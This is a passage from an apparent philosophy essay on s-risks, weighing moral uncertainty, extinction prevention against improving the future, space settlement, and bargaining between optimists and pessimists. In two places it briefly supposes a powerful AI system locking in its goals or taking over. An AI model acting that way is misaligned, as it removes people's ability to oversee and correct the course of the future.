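A moral parliament avoids the conversion. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. Clara's parliament would have ninety-nine delegates for the humans-only view and one for the view that all beings count equally. The parliament would vote to create the worked future, but the single delegate might persuade the others to leave the wild animals behind, since they would lose nothing they value by agreeing. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor expect suffering reduction to get many votes in such a parliament, since it matters on many views that also value other things.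 But the result depends on the bargaining rules, and a small minority can lose even when it has far more at stake than anyone else.

The third method is to look for actions that are good on most plausible views, even if they aren't the best option on any of them. DiGiovanni suggests that reducing s-risks may be such an action. People disagree about what makes a future good, but on most moral views we should prevent severe suffering.

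### Whether nearly everyone should want to reduce s-risks

We can test this claim on the worked future. If the civilisation cured the 10^17 people in agony and they then flourished, that would be an improvement according to nearly every view discussed so far. On the total view, the change would be worth +2 × 10^17. Average welfare would also rise, and there would be fewer miserable lives, which matters to anyone who accepts the Asymmetry.

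There is less agreement about the digital workers. Suppose that improving their lives until they were neutral would make the flourishing people 1 percent worse off. Someone who gives the workers a 0.05 probability of sentience would calculate an expected gain of 5 × 10^19 and a loss of 10^18, and would strongly favour the change. Someone who is sure that only humans count would see only the loss. So the claim that nearly everyone opposes severe suffering is most convincing when everyone agrees that the victims count, but the largest s-risks may involve beings whose moral status is disputed.

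How we reduce the risk also matters, because methods that make a future better have much wider appeal than methods that make it less likely to happen. Stopping the civilisation from ever existing would prevent all of its suffering, but on the total view, if only people count, it would also prevent nearly everything of value.

People who approve of reducing s-risks may still think something else should come first. DiGiovanni accepts that a classical utilitarian might give priority to securing a flourishing future if s-risks are improbable enough, and he thinks the worst ones are much less likely than human extinction. But he, like Althaus and Gloor, also argues that reducing s-risks may be easier than creating a utopia, because a utopia requires many things to go right, whereas we can avoid the worst outcomes without achieving the best ones. When Althaus and Gloor wrote, they knew of only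 one organisation that worked mainly on s-risks, so some of the easiest opportunities were probably still available.

We also may not know which actions reduce s-risks, because small changes now could have unpredictable effects over thousands of years. DiGiovanni replies that the world might soon enter a very long-lasting state, for example if a powerful AI system locks in its goals. We would then need to predict only which state the world enters, though we would still have to know which states are likely to lead to vast suffering. Unless we know that, no moral view gives us much reason to prefer one action over another.

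### Keeping our options open

According to DiGiovanni, MacAskill draws a different lesson from moral uncertainty. He argues that we should first prevent extinction, so that people with more time to reflect can decide what to do. If they conclude that a large civilisation would be bad, they can choose not to build one. But if humanity goes extinct when a large civilisation would have been good, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

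Suppose survival has a 60 percent chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 40 percent chance of leading to one worth −200. Its expected value is −20. But if people in the bad future have some chance of recognising that it is bad and raising its value to zero, survival is worth more. Its expected value is positive if that chance is above 25 percent.

DiGiovanni replies that bad futures tend to be ones in which nobody with ordinary human values is in control. An AI system may have taken over, or settlers may have spread out before reflecting and now be too far apart to coordinate. The 25 percent in the example has to be the chance of correcting the future if it is bad. People might have a 60 percent chance overall of being able to change course, but have that ability only in the good future, where they don't need it.

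Keeping options open still has some value despite this reply. Some bad futures may result from ignorance. For example, a civilisation might wrongly believe that its digital workers feel nothing, and its members might change their minds if they learned the truth. But they would also have to be willing to give up what the workers produce. MacAskill's argument therefore supports preserving people's ability to reflect and change course more strongly than it supports survival alone. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes his own goal in similar terms, as a temporary state he calls "viatopia", from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future.

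### Preventing extinction or improving the future

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing the risk of extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets lead to utopia, many lead to great happiness and some serious suffering, and the worst lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether to buy more depends on whether we expect the prizes to make up for the losses. Someone whose N-ratio exceeds her E-ratio should try to remove the worst tickets instead.

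The *Better Futures* essays also emphasise quality, but for more optimistic reasons. In the essays, the future's expected value is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves it almost worthless ("Surviving") multiplied by its expected value if we avoid one ("Flourishing"). According to Forethought, MacAskill now puts Flourishing at 5 to 10 percent of the value of the best futures we could achieve. If Surviving is 80 percent, an illustrative figure, and Flourishing is 10 percent, the future's expected value is 8 percent of that best value. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10 percent, but doubling Flourishing would raise it to 16 percent.

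The comparison leaves out how hard each improvement would be. MacAskill (2025) says in *Introducing Better Futures* that work on Flourishing has more to gain and gets less attention, but is probably harder to make progress on. If a given effort could either halve the risk of catastrophe or raise Flourishing from 10 to 10.5 percent, it would be better spent on survival.

Pessimists reach a different conclusion from the same formula. If Flourishing is −10 percent, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 100 percent lowers the expected value from −0.08 to −0.1. Raising Flourishing helps whether it starts above or below zero, so optimists and pessimists can agree on it more easily. They would still have to agree on what counts as flourishing, and some interventions affect both Flourishing and the chance of survival. Althaus and Gloor think greater global stability would probably improve both.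 Shelters might help humanity survive a disaster, but they could make the future worse if the survivors rebuilt a world with worse values and more dangerous arms races.

### Whether to settle space

Settling other planets could protect humanity from extinction, but it could also multiply suffering. In a 2018 article, Émile Torres argued that we should delay settlement for as long as possible. In Torres's view, scattered populations would develop into different species with their own religions and politics, and they would have reason to fear one another. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people need a powerful ruler to keep them from fighting. Torres thinks no ruler could do this across interstellar distances, so settlers would live in permanent fear of war.

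Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can control only places its messages can reach within about three months and its armies within about six. Mars is close enough, but light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. Gottlieb also explains that distance protects people because a catastrophe in one settlement is less likely to affect another far away. So the settlements that do most to prevent extinction are also the ones where it would be hardest to stop a cruel ruler.

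Milan Ćirković answers Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He argues that aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings no longer shaped by it would probably be more peaceful. He also argues that an invasion would be slow and expensive, that defenders would have a large advantage, and that invaders could use billions of undefended stars instead. Torres worries about weapons that could destroy a galaxy, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. He adds that humans could become just as diverse on Earth, where they would be within easy reach of their enemies, and that only a repressive government could prevent that diversity.

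These are good reasons to doubt that interstellar war is inevitable, though the claim about peaceful descendants is speculative. But the worked future's people in agony, wild animals and digital workers could all exist in a peaceful civilisation, so showing that war is avoidable wouldn't answer Vinding's doubt that flourishing can make up for so much misery. Ćirković says that the good side of vast simulations would make up for the bad even on the most suffering-averse theories, but this is false on any theory that says happiness can't outweigh torture.

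His stronger point is that if humans stayed at home, wild animals would go on suffering on Earth, and another intelligent species might settle the galaxy instead. Someone might support human settlement even with a very high N-ratio if they expected other species to treat their victims worse than humans would. However, we have no evidence about whether such species exist or how they would behave.

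Gottlieb is more hopeful about humans. He argues that much suffering is a by-product of people getting what they want cheaply. Few people enjoy the suffering of chickens, and farmers would have little reason to raise them if laboratories could grow equally good meat. Settlers would have a strong incentive to develop such meat because keeping livestock in space is impractical. The argument is plausible for farming, but the suffering of the digital workers in the worked example would also be a by-product. Technology might replace one group of victims with another that is larger and harder to recognise, and Althaus and Gloor point out that technology has so far been bad for farm animals.

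Gottlieb doesn't claim to have resolved the question. On his framework, a person should oppose space settlement if their N-ratio exceeds their E-ratio by enough and they think settlement would make s-risks worse, even if it would also prevent extinction. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* stresses that we can never rule out a dystopia once we settle space. That may be enough reason to oppose settlement for someone who thinks it wrong to impose a risk of torment for other people's benefit. But Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that no option is safe. Keeping most of the universe as a nature reserve may satisfy some environmentalists, while anyone who values new flourishing lives will think we have wasted nearly everything.

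The two sides may disagree less about what to do now. Gottlieb notes that the case for settlement as insurance doesn't require us to start immediately, and that it might be better to wait until we are wiser. Supporters could accept a long delay without giving up much if they think the risk of extinction is currently low, but not if they think we are living through an especially dangerous period.

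### Cooperation between optimists and pessimists

Althaus and Gloor prioritize reducing suffering, yet they recommend that people who share this priority cooperate with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future. They think other people's values are often legitimate and that both groups would achieve more by working together than by obstructing each other. Tomasik likewise advises against opposing other people's dreams of space travel, and would rather try to make a spacefaring future good if it happens.

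Both sides could gain from safeguards in the worked future. Leaving out the animals and workers, suppose safeguards could reduce the rate of agony from one in a thousand people to one in a million, but would also reduce the number of flourishing lives by 1 percent. For an optimist with an N-ratio of 1, the future's value would fall by a little under 1 percent. For a pessimist with an N-ratio of 10,000, the future would change from terrible to very good. If the pessimist had even a 2 percent chance of preventing the civilisation by opposing it, the optimist would do better to accept the safeguards in return for the pessimist's support. A pessimist with a lexical view should prefer the safeguards too.

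Dividing up territory would be less useful. Forethought imagines that people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the other galaxies, so that each group gets nearly everything it wants. A pessimist gains little from having her own galaxy, because she most wants other people not to create suffering in theirs. Any agreement with her would have to restrict what they do in their galaxies, and somebody would have to enforce it across distances at which governments may not work.

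Bargaining also creates a risk of threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. The more Bob cares about suffering, the more he will give up, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. On views that give suffering great weight, threats carried out with a small share of a civilisation's resources could cancel most of the value of everything else. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. But it isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system strong enough to prevent them, or that such a system would last.
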